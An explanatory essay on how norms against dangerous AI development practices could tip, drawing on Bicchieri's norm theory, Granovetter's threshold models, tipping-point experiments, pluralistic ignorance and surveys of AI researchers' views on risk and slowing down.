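# Norm Tipping Points in AI Development: When Individual Research Decisions Shift Agreement Against a Dangerous Practice

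## What a norm against a dangerous practice is

A norm tipping point is the share of people who must refuse a practice for refusal to spread by itself. Below that share, refusal dies out. In AI development, the people are researchers and the companies that employ them, and a practice is any definable thing they do, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No field of study has this name. The ideas come mainly from philosophers and social scientists who study norms, and partly from game theory and the history of physics and biology.

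Suppose a manager asks a researcher to start a training run in which an AI model rewrites parts of its own training code and nobody checks the changes. She thinks this is reckless, and several colleagues have told her over lunch that they agree. If she refuses and they don't, the manager gives the job to one of them, the run goes ahead, and she loses some standing without having prevented anything. If most of them refuse with her, the run may not start, and any colleague who accepts will have to justify it. Her private gain from the practice, meaning what she gets from it regardless of what anyone thinks (speed, money, a result to her name), is the same in both cases. To decide, she has to consider how dangerous the run is and also guess what her colleagues will do, while they make the same guess about her.

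### Two beliefs and a conditional preference

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri based her account of norms on this kind of dependence. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough of its members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. Each person must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect her to follow it (a normative expectation). These beliefs are enough for some people, because they accept the expectation as legitimate. Others will comply only if they also think that those who expect it of them might reward or punish them.

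The normative expectation is a belief about other people's opinions, and it can differ from one's own opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that a person's belief about what society says one should do, rather than what that person thought right, best accounted for discriminatory behaviour. A count of AI researchers who privately disapprove of a practice is therefore weak evidence that a norm against it exists, and even weaker evidence that anyone will act on it.

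Bicchieri also distinguishes people who would follow a rule if their expectations were met from people who do follow it. A norm can exist with only the first group. Suppose everyone at that lunch knows of a rule against unchecked training runs and would follow it if the others did, but expects that the others wouldn't. On her definition, they have a norm even though nobody follows it.

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) uses two-player games that help show how the same people with the same opinions can end up either following a norm or ignoring it. Two companies would both be safer if neither used some practice, yet each gains by using it whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only stable outcome is that both use the practice. A norm changes the payoffs. A company that uses the practice alone now loses reputation or staff, so it would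 rather avoid the practice if its rival does too. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. This assumes that a company acting alone loses more from disapproval than it gains from the practice. If the private gain is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma remains, and no amount of shared opinion creates a second stable outcome.

### What a norm is not

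Bicchieri points out that "others did it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but a very poor one for breaking a moral norm, which makes it a useful test for telling the two apart. An engineer who would refuse to work on autonomous weapons even if all her colleagues worked on them has a moral conviction.

A convention differs in another way, since following it serves each person's own interest and nobody is tempted to break it. Researchers state the size of a language model in parameters because their readers do, and someone who invented a private unit would only confuse people. Social norms arise where individual and group interests conflict, so they tend to need sanctions.

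Company policies and laws have identifiable authors. Baronchelli (2024) recounts in *Shaping new norms for AI* that when ChatGPT appeared, the publisher Springer decided that it could not be listed as the author of a paper. That decision is a policy, which binds the people who deal with Springer and can be changed by its management. The European Union's AI Act is a law, so a company that breaks it faces formal penalties whether or not its competitors comply. Baronchelli also describes an informal norm among scientists of declaring that they used ChatGPT to edit a text. This is much closer to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because an author who came to believe that nobody else declared such use would soon feel foolish for doing so.

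Different reasons for refusing a dangerous practice can look identical from outside. A researcher who declines to start an unchecked run may be obeying her conscience, her employer or her sense of what colleagues will think, and quite possibly all three. To tell which, one has to ask what she would do if the others stopped refusing. This also matters for whether tipping is possible, because refusal can spread or collapse through people watching each other only if it depends on what others do.

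### How refusal spreads and how it collapses

*The Rules We Live By* deliberately doesn't specify how many people count as "enough others." People differ in how many others they need and in how many they think already refuse. A person's threshold is the share of others who must already refuse a practice before she refuses too. The engineer with the moral conviction has a threshold of zero. People like her, who refuse regardless of what others do, make up a committed minority.

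Suppose she is on the team and says no. One colleague, who was willing to refuse if one other person did, now joins her, and their two refusals are enough for someone more cautious. A cascade is a series of refusals in which each triggers the next. It may spread to the whole team, or stop after two people because the next most willing colleague was waiting for five. The tipping point is the share of refusers past which refusal keeps spreading on its own, and the critical mass is the smallest committed minority that can get the group there. A decision is pivotal if the group would not have tipped without it. The next section uses simple arithmetic to derive these quantities from the spread of thresholds in a group.

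In Bicchieri's account, a person changes her behaviour when she believes her threshold has been reached, whether or not it has. An exaggerated rumour of refusals might therefore lead many others to refuse, but an actual refusal has no such effect if nobody hears about it.

Unravelling is a cascade in the other direction, in which each breach of a norm makes the next more likely. Bicchieri notes that in laboratory games that set private against common interest, players usually begin by cooperating, then stop abruptly once they see that cooperating leaves them worse off. In *The Rules We Live By*, she hypothesises that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because breaches stay hidden, then decay very quickly once people learn how common the breaches were. If she is right, a norm about how to train AI models could appear to hold for years despite common breaches, because companies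 train their models in private.

### Speech, conduct and punishment

A norm against a dangerous practice need not tip at a single moment, because at least three things can shift at different times: what people say about the practice, whether they engage in it, and whether they make trouble for those who do.

Saying that a practice is wrong is usually easier than giving it up. Bicchieri notes that when conduct is hard to observe, people can endorse a norm publicly while often breaking it in private. Public statements and conduct can also differ when conduct is visible. On 23 May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a statement in favour of strong public oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Two days later, Baronchelli notes, it threatened that it might leave Europe if the European Union regulated too much. A company can consistently want oversight and dislike a particular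 draft of it, but anyone who had used the statement to predict OpenAI's conduct would have had to revise the prediction.

People can also respect a norm by avoiding situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They didn't break the norm of reciprocity, though an observer would not have seen anyone follow it. An AI company can similarly avoid a norm that applies only to "dangerous" models by deciding that its own model is not dangerous.

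Punishment for breaking a social norm is informal. At work it includes gossip and blacklisting, and for an AI researcher it might mean not getting a job offer. But somebody has to do the punishing, which is unpleasant and can sometimes harm the punisher. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes one way around this problem, using political correctness as an example. Some people punish offenders because they believe in the rule, and others because they fear being punished for letting offenders off. Once that fear takes hold, she argues, a rule could persist even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it. This could happen with a good rule, such as a norm against a reckless practice, or a bad one, such as a norm against calling that practice reckless.

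So a change in one of the three is poor evidence about the others. An open letter with many signatures shows that what people say has changed, but not that any signatory has turned down a project or would think less of a friend who accepted one.

### How the question reached AI

In an essay published on 22 December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, complained that people who feared AI might destroy humanity had spent years on the technical problem of making it safe and had hardly considered slowing it down. They tended to imagine that slowing it would take either sabotage or a world government. Grace listed more ordinary methods, including shared norms between companies about when to pause a model's deployment, stigma on risky actions, and help for researchers to stop their work collectively if they thought it might kill everyone.

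She supported this with a list of technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, from human cloning to geoengineering. The list is good evidence that restraint happens, but much weaker evidence about norms, because the law was responsible for much of the restraint in several of her cases. The American drug regulator stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, and China imprisoned the man who edited babies' genes there.

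Her more lasting contribution to this question is a small game. Two players choose whether to build a powerful AI system. A player who builds gives up one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units and nobody takes anything. A player who expects the other to hold back loses nothing by holding back too, but loses one unit on average by building. A player who expects the other to build loses ten units by holding back and six on average by building. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, like the researcher with the training run. The danger alone makes each choice depend on the other, even without disapproval from colleagues.

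Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With her payoffs, it holds only when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent (she doesn't state these bounds, but they follow from her figures). Below that range, a player always does better by building. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, a player would hold back alongside a cautious rival only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than eight times the gain from winning. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, but a player who discounts the risk or thinks mostly about the next year may not weigh it that way.

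Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this. The number is small because leaders can set policy for everyone under them. At first, the result would be ten company policies. These would amount to a social norm only if each leader kept to the policy because the others did and thought they all should.

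In 2024 Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form in large groups, wrote a theoretical account of where new norms for AI could come from. He uses "norm" broadly to include laws and conventions. Governments can impose norms, but AI changes faster than laws do, and hurried rules can be bad. For example, a British act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, and it stayed in force for 31 years. Informal institutions such as journals and universities act sooner, but they copy one another, so the standard that spreads may simply be the one set by the earliest or most prestigious institution.

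Norms can also arise without an authority behind them. Baronchelli cites models, experiments and data suggesting that several candidate norms compete, perhaps for a long time, until one takes over very quickly. There may be no early signal, and the winner need not be the best candidate. A committed minority above the critical mass can still overturn an established norm.

This is the closest the early discussion came to a theory of tipping for AI, though his cases are students and authors using chatbots, and much of the experimental work behind it concerns conventions. It is unclear how far those findings apply to a researcher who turns down the training run, because she gives up her private gain, while someone who adopts a new name for a thing gives up very little.

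## How a small group can tip a norm: the model and its tests

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) calculated how a riot can spread through a crowd as people who join lead others to join. He meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each, including whether to go on strike and whether to walk out of a boring lecture. Refusing to take part in a dangerous practice is also a choice of this kind.

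### One hundred researchers

Suppose 100 researchers in a laboratory must each decide whether to refuse a practice, and each can see how many others have refused so far. Each researcher has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before they will. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 refuses first, which leads the one with a threshold of 1 to refuse. Those two refusals bring in the researcher with a threshold of 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 refuse.

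If the researcher who needed one other refuser is slightly more cautious and needs two, the cascade ends with one person. The person with a threshold of 0 still refuses, but nobody will join a single refuser. The other 99 thresholds are unchanged, and the average threshold has risen by 0.01.

Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe one of his two crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a deranged man break a window. A visitor to the laboratory would make the same mistake, concluding in one case that the staff firmly opposed the practice and in the other that all but one crank accepted it. Yet the two staffs have almost identical opinions. An opinion survey would hardly help her predict what they would do, because the outcome depends on whether anyone has a threshold of exactly 1, and she couldn't tell that from an average.

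The even spread of thresholds makes this example unusually fragile. Granovetter calculated what happens when crowds of 100 people are drawn at random from a population with such a spread. About 37 percent of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. Another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person acts alone. If laboratories hired at random from a field like this, about half of them would see one refusal at most, while some of the others would see a great many. An observer might attribute the difference to culture or leadership, even though it came from luck in hiring.

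### Where refusal comes to rest

The general form of the model needs one function. Let x be the share of the group that refuses at present, and let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is at most x. These are the people who will refuse at the next step. If r(t) is the share refusing at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process comes to rest where F(x) = x, because the share of people willing to refuse then equals the share already refusing.

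A group can have several resting points, and they aren't all stable. Suppose slightly more people refuse than at a resting point. If F(x) is smaller than x, some of the people refusing have thresholds above x, so they go back to the practice and the share falls to where it was. If F(x) is larger than x, the extra refusals bring in still more people and the share keeps rising. A resting point is stable if small changes in either direction die out. It is a tipping point if they grow, towards general refusal if the share rises and towards general acceptance of the practice if it falls. On a graph, the curve F crosses the diagonal F(x) = x from above at a stable point and from below at a tipping point.

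For a large group whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Granovetter's formula gives two stable levels of refusal, just under 1 percent and very close to 100 percent, with a tipping point at about 14 percent. If a scandal briefly led 10 percent of the group to refuse, refusal would shrink back to under 1 percent, but if it led 20 percent to refuse, nearly everyone would follow.

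The critical mass in this group is much smaller than 14 percent. Suppose a campaign persuades a few people, chosen at random, to refuse unconditionally. If it persuades 3 percent of the group, refusal grows a little and stops at between 5 and 6 percent. If it persuades 4 percent, refusal keeps growing. Those people bring in colleagues with thresholds of 4 or 5 percent, who bring in others with thresholds of 6 or 7, and the group passes the tipping point without further help. Reports of a "tipping percentage" often don't specify whether the figure is the tipping point or the critical mass.

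Granovetter used the same kind of bell curve to show that crowds with the same average threshold can behave very differently. He kept the average at 25 people in a crowd of 100 and gradually increased the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of people who ended up rioting rose gradually to about six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly 100. The wider spread meant that more people had very low thresholds, and there were enough of them to set off nearly everyone else. So a field that becomes more divided about a practice can move from almost no refusals to almost complete refusal, even if its average opinion doesn't change.

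### Where a threshold comes from

Granovetter treated a threshold as the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks, but he didn't specify where either comes from. Yanagizawa-Drott's (2026) survey of research on norm change divides an action's worth to a person into three components: her own valuation of it, its material payoff and the effect of social interactions. These components and a few simplifying assumptions are enough to calculate a threshold.

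Let refusing be worth *a* to a researcher when the people around her also refuse, because they respect her for it and protect her. If a share x of them refuse, refusing is worth *ax* to her. Let continuing with the practice be worth *b* among people who also continue, which makes it worth *b*(1 − x). The practice also brings her a private gain *c*, whatever anyone else does. Refusing pays when

*ax* > *b*(1 − x) + *c*,

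which is the same as

x > (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, a researcher with no private gain from the practice refuses once more than 25 percent of the others do. A private gain of 1 raises her threshold to 50 percent. A private gain of 3 raises it to 100 percent, so she does better by continuing unless everyone else refuses. Above 3, she does better by continuing even if everyone else refuses. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma again, and the group has no tipping point.

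If all the researchers have the same payoffs, they have the same threshold, and that threshold is the tipping point. If their private gains differ, so do their thresholds. With *a* still at 3 and *b* at 1, private gains that run evenly from −1 to 3 give thresholds that run evenly from 0 to 100 percent, as they do among the 100 researchers. A negative private gain means that the practice harms someone more than it benefits her, perhaps because she would be ashamed of it. At −1 her threshold is 0, and she belongs to the committed minority.

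The formula also helps compare ways of making refusal easier. With *a* at 3 and both *b* and *c* at 1, the threshold is 50 percent. If colleagues or outside donors doubled the value of refusing alongside others, for instance by paying for lawyers or finding new jobs for groups who refuse, the threshold would fall to 29 percent. Removing the private gain instead would lower it slightly more, to 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that support for refusers grows linearly with their share. If real support comes only once a union or a famous scientist joins, early refusals will be harder than the formula implies.

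Grace's two-player game about building powerful AI gives a less encouraging threshold. With the payoffs Grace uses, a player should hold back only if they are more than 80 percent sure that their rival will too. Competition between AI developers can raise that threshold further.

When the social penalty for moving directly to a new norm is too large, an intermediate norm can serve as a stepping stone. La Ferrara (2025) states the conditions for this and applies the idea to changes in female genital cutting in Somalia. Suppose that staff at a laboratory do a certain kind of training run without checks. They value ending these runs at 4 units, but anyone who stopped would lose 5 units in standing, so nobody stops. A rule that a second person must check each run might be worth 2 units to them and lose them only 1 unit in standing, so they adopt it. If ending the runs then brings another 2 units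 and loses them only 1 more in standing, they do that too. The intermediate norm works here because people lose less standing in total from two small departures from what colleagues do than from one large one.

### Who sees whom

In the simplest version of the model, everyone sees everyone else and gives all of them equal weight. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count twice as much as strangers. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined in. If he weighted everyone equally, he would stay out. But 20 of his friends are in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. Counting friends twice, he gets 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

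Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated friendships in the crowd whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100. In the altered crowd, where nobody has a threshold of 1, friendships rarely raised the total above five or ten. In the example of the 100 researchers, complete refusal thus depends on each researcher giving everyone's decision equal weight, which people in a real laboratory are unlikely to do.

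In 2002 the network scientist Duncan Watts analysed a version in which people watch only their own contacts. A researcher who refuses once a quarter of her contacts have needs to see only one refusal if she has four contacts, but five if she has twenty. A cascade that starts from one person therefore needs a connected chain of people whom a single refusal can move. The chain breaks if people have too few contacts, because the network splits into separate pieces, or too many, because one refusal is then too small a share of what each person sees. Watts found that large cascades occur between these extremes, and that when people have nearly too many contacts, such cascades are rare but spread to almost everyone. On this account, a researcher's refusal might move her team of five but not the thousands of people who read about it online.

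The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy drew a related distinction in 2007, between things that spread after one contact and things that need reinforcement from several. News that somebody has refused a project can reach another company through a single friendship. Refusing one's own project is risky, and a person may want to see two or three people she knows do it first. For refusals to spread from one company to another, several people at the first need to know several people at the second. Long-distance ties can therefore be poor at spreading risky behaviour, even though they are excellent for spreading information.

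### The origin of the 25 percent figure

Historical cases of sudden norm change can't show exactly how large the committed minority had to be, because nobody can rerun them with a minority of a different size. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, therefore created small societies online and varied the size of the minority. Earlier estimates of the critical mass had ranged from 10 percent in simulations of language to 30 to 40 percent in studies of women's position in organisations.

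Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it without consulting each other. Both players gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but didn't know who the partner was or how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. Then a few confederates, whom the experimenters had placed in the group, all began typing the same new name in every round.

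The confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25 percent, and by the final round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, most ordinary players switched. In one matched pair of groups, adding a single confederate turned failure into success. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the critical mass appears to lie in that range. The contrast was sharp, but ten groups is a small sample.

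The payoff formula also gives a threshold of 25 percent for *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, but those payoffs don't describe the naming game. Both names paid the same in that game, so *a* equals *b*, and there was no private gain. The formula then gives a threshold of 50 percent, because a player does best to type whichever name more than half of her partners use. The confederates succeeded with about 25 percent because players judged the group from a limited number of encounters.

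In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data, players remember roughly their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about one player in 70 will by chance have met it in most of those encounters and will switch to it. Each switch makes the next player slightly more likely to switch. With a minority of 15 percent, the chance is only about one in 1,500, too small for switching to spread. Memory length matters for the same reason. In their simulations, players who remembered only four encounters switched when the minority was a little over 10 percent, while players who remembered 100 did not switch until it reached 40 percent.

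Other changes to the simulations mattered less. When each player could meet only ten others, the critical mass fell slightly but stayed above 20 percent. A committed minority could still win when a match on the old name was worth twice as much as a match on the new one, and less than 10 percent was enough when a match on the new name was worth twice as much.

### Norms that people would rather leave

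The players in the naming game had no reason to care which name won. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports a large laboratory experiment in which participants did have a reason to care about the outcome. Their preferences moved gradually away from an established norm, so each participant had to weigh the benefit of leaving it against the drawback of differing from everyone else. In a column on the study, Andreoni and colleagues explain that outside the laboratory it is hard to tell whether a norm still matches people's attitudes.

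A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 96 percent of the experimental societies. This supports Granovetter's approach better than the naming game does, because people in these experiments gave something up by conforming. However, the experimenters had set the payoffs, so they knew what people lost by conforming and what change would bring. Nobody has this information about AI researchers.

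When Andreoni and colleagues let participants choose the penalty for nonconformity, the participants set it too high and kept a norm that had become bad for them. The payoff formula shows how this can happen. Suppose every researcher in a laboratory would rather refuse a practice, so *c* is −1 for all of them. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the threshold is 0 and everyone refuses at once. If the staff value conformity more, and *a* and *b* are both 5, the threshold rises to 40 percent and they can continue indefinitely with a practice none of them wants. The problem gets worse if each also mistakes the others' silence for agreement.

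The people who started change in the experiment tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the rest. A laboratory that selects for agreeable people may therefore have few who would be the first to refuse, even if many would gladly refuse after others had. Societies in the experiment also abandoned bad norms more readily when a policy helped their members reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

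### Whom to persuade first

In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) used mathematical models and simulations to study how far change would spill over from the people a campaign persuades to people it doesn't reach, taking female genital cutting as their example. Of the strategies they compared, starting with people who already disliked the practice usually produced the least spillover, even though a campaign would naturally begin with them.

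A team of ten researchers shows why. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 9, where a threshold is the number of others who must refuse before that person will. Left alone, the four people with the lowest thresholds refuse and the cascade stops. Now a campaigner can persuade any two members to refuse unconditionally. If she picks the people with thresholds of 2 and 3, she changes nothing, because they would have refused anyway. If she picks the person with a threshold of 9 and one of those with a threshold of 8, three people refuse unconditionally. The colleagues with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 join them, which makes six. The three with thresholds of 6 follow, which makes nine, and then the last person refuses too.

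This advice assumes the campaigner can persuade the most resistant people, but often she can't. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, in which the participants most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. When they added this to the simulations, most of the advantage of targeting resistant people disappeared. The advantage also shrank when people associated mainly with like-minded people. Under those conditions a random sample did best, because it placed a few committed people in every cluster.

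The spread of thresholds before the campaign began often mattered more than whom the campaign chose. Under every strategy, spillovers were large if most people were already fairly willing to change and small if most were strongly resistant, although in the resistant case the campaign still changed the people it persuaded directly. This suggests some caution about campaigns in AI that recruit mainly through groups already worried about catastrophe. They may gain many signatures from people who would have been among the first to refuse, and so do little to move the rest of the field.

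Efferson and colleagues also offer a rough way to judge whether a tipping point exists. If people who follow a practice live among people who don't, and both groups persist, social pressure has not pushed everyone one way, so the population is a poor candidate for tipping. If nearly everyone follows the practice, people may be waiting for one another to stop, or they may simply prefer it. A limited push can start a cascade only if they are waiting for one another. Universal use of a method by AI companies therefore doesn't by itself show that each would stop if the others did.

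### When refusal becomes a badge

People also use their conduct to show which group they belong to. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested how this affects a cascade. Around the time of the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited 566 Democrats and 235 Republicans and put them in groups of 12, each with supporters of only one party. Players met in random pairs for up to 45 rounds, chose between two options, and earned more if their choices matched.

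Once a group had settled on an option, Ehret and colleagues changed the payoffs for a random half of its members so that the other option paid them more whatever their partners did. The remaining members kept their old payoffs, under which they earned the most by matching their partners. The options were labeled with the neutral symbols @ and # in some groups and with images of a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden in others. The images did not affect earnings.

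With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the half of each group that the experimenters had targeted. Spillovers averaged 69 percent of the largest possible amount, which corresponds to about 85 percent of a group choosing the new option. The political images had helped groups agree on an option at the start, but they made it much harder for groups to leave it later, and the average spillover was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only some players switched, so they kept failing to match and losing money. Players with stronger feelings against the other side were less likely to switch.

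This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a minority of a given size. Half of each group had a direct financial reason to change, twice the share that was enough in the naming game, and the others still did not follow. If AI researchers come to see refusing a practice as the mark of a faction, such as people who fear AI catastrophe or oppose a particular company, each new refusal may confirm to others that refusing is not for them. Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between conduct and identity before trying to change the conduct, though they knew of little evidence on whether this works. In AI, weakening that link might mean presenting a check on training runs as ordinary good engineering.

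In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, some desire to differ from another group could help a small campaign unsettle the old norm if people conformed strongly within their own group, but more often it made spillovers much smaller. They also describe a backlash in the Meru district of Kenya, where a council of local leaders banned female genital cutting in 1956. Many people regarded the council as a tool of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut one another with razor blades.

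### Why 25 percent is not a forecast for AI

Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be a universal value. The most important difference between their task and AI development is that the old name brought no private gain. Even in the simulations that favoured the old name, a player earned the higher payoff only by matching a partner. A company that trains a model by a faster but more dangerous method keeps the time it saves whether or not others approve. In the payoff formula, this gain raises the threshold, and if it is large enough, no minority can tip the group.

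Efferson and colleagues make a similar criticism of results from games in which all conventions are equally good. People would change their behaviour relatively easily if they were indifferent between a harmful tradition and its replacement. Ehret and colleagues did include a private gain in their experiment, but they attached it to the new option, so half the players profited by changing. In AI development, the dangerous practice usually brings the money and prestige.

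The size of the stakes also matters. The naming experiments offered people ten cents for typing a name, so they are weak evidence of how someone behaves when she might lose a job, a visa or years of work. High stakes could also help a norm against a practice, because a person who believes an experiment might kill people has a stronger reason to refuse it than anyone has to prefer one name for a face. The naming experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

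Players in the naming game also had equal power, and random pairing gave each the same chance of influencing others. In an AI company, the head of research can cancel a project that fifty junior researchers could stop only by refusing together. Across companies, the numbers are too small for the percentage to mean much. If five developers could carry out a practice, the share refusing could be 20 or 40 percent but never 25, and a refusal by the largest would matter more than one by the smallest. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) observe that no way of triggering tipping is foolproof, and that attempts outside the laboratory have had varied results.

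The confederates in the naming game also had an advantage over real refusers because they stayed in the group. A researcher who refuses may resign in protest or lose her job, and her former colleagues then no longer count her among the refusers around them. In the group with an average threshold of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, nearly everyone joined when an extra 4 percent refused unconditionally. If a quarter of that 4 percent leave and the company replaces them with people willing to do the work before others have had time to follow, refusal stops at under 6 percent.

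## Private doubts and public silence among AI researchers

In Granovetter's model, people respond to the refusals they can see, not to opinions their colleagues keep to themselves. Researchers' private views of a practice can therefore change a great deal while their conduct barely changes, and a field can come close to a tipping point without anyone knowing.

In the large group described earlier, thresholds average 25 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and just under 1 percent refuse. If everyone becomes slightly more worried about the practice, each person needs slightly fewer others to refuse first. When the average threshold has fallen to 22 percent, Granovetter's formula gives just under 3 percent refusing, so a manager watching for trouble would see about two more refusals per hundred staff. If the average falls one more point, to 21 percent, refusals no longer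 settle at a low level and nearly everyone refuses.

### The opinion that is safe to state

The economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of how private opinion can change unnoticed. He uses the term preference falsification for cases where social pressure leads people to publicly misrepresent what they want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody.

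In Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say in public weighs how others will treat her against the discomfort of saying something she doesn't believe. How others treat her depends on how many people already say the same thing. If she comes to dislike the government more, the discomfort grows, and fewer others need to speak out before she does. Until then, she goes on praising the government, so nobody can see that she has changed her mind. A small shock, such as a protest that the police fail to break up, can then set off a cascade. Kuran cites a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

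Preference falsification also distorts the evidence researchers use to judge what their colleagues think. If a manager asks at a meeting whether a training run is safe enough and a worried researcher says yes, her colleagues count her as a supporter and become more careful about voicing their own worries. After a change, people can instead overestimate past opposition. Kuran noted that when a regime falls, its former supporters have reason to claim that they always opposed it. If a norm against some AI practice takes hold, researchers' recollections will probably exaggerate how many of them had secretly disapproved.

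### Mistaking silence for agreement

In a state of pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. Kuran's citizens, by contrast, may well suspect that their neighbours are pretending too.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the classic study in 1993, on drinking at Princeton University. They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the average student was. The mean rating was 5.3 for themselves and 7.0 for the average student. If the sample was typical and the answers were honest, the two numbers should have been about the same. Students apparently knew they were partly faking their own comfort but thought everyone else's was real.

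Prentice and Miller also interviewed 50 second-year students in September and again in December. Over the term, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while the women's did not. In another study, students were less willing to take action over a ban on beer kegs if they thought their view of it was out of step with campus opinion. So pluralistic ignorance can keep people from acting, and some may eventually adopt the view they wrongly attributed to everyone else. A newcomer to an AI company who hides her doubts for a year may lose them.

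### Ten researchers and one meeting

Suppose all ten researchers on a team want to stop a practice, and each will refuse if she knows six others will. Nobody refuses, because nobody is willing to be among the first six. An organiser then surveys them anonymously and emails them all the finding that every one of them would refuse if six others did. Anyone who reads the email now knows how willing her colleagues are, but a colleague who hasn't opened it may still believe she is alone.

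If each colleague has an 80 percent chance of having read the email, the chance that at least six of the other nine have read it is 91 percent. A researcher who wants to be 95 percent sure before she risks her job will keep working, and so will everyone else who reasons the same way. Even someone who would settle for 90 percent should hesitate if she suspects that her colleagues want 95, because she needs them to refuse as well as to have read the email.

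These doubts disappear if the organiser reads the result aloud with all ten in the room. The result is then common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who expects the others to keep working will still keep working herself, but the ten can now agree on a day to stop, and each has good reason to expect the others to keep to it.

### What researchers tell surveys

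If AI researchers resembled this team, anonymous surveys should reveal a majority against some practice that the field openly accepts. AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of such surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the latest edition and three earlier ones, from 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778).

For the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent responded and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Asked how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power,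 they gave a median answer of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 edition. The median was also 5 percent in the first edition, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, but the question then was about an "extremely bad" long-run impact.

The median estimate of catastrophe doubled, but the share of researchers who wanted to slow down hardly changed. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest edition, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The 2023 figures were almost the same, at about 35, 27 and 35 percent, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent. A secret ballot of this population at the end of 2024 would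 have shown the field divided into thirds, with no hidden majority for slowing.

Two years later, a majority of AI researchers may have favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers held this view. The result matches a Cybernews survey, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says was conducted online from 1 to 9 October among 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 percent of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

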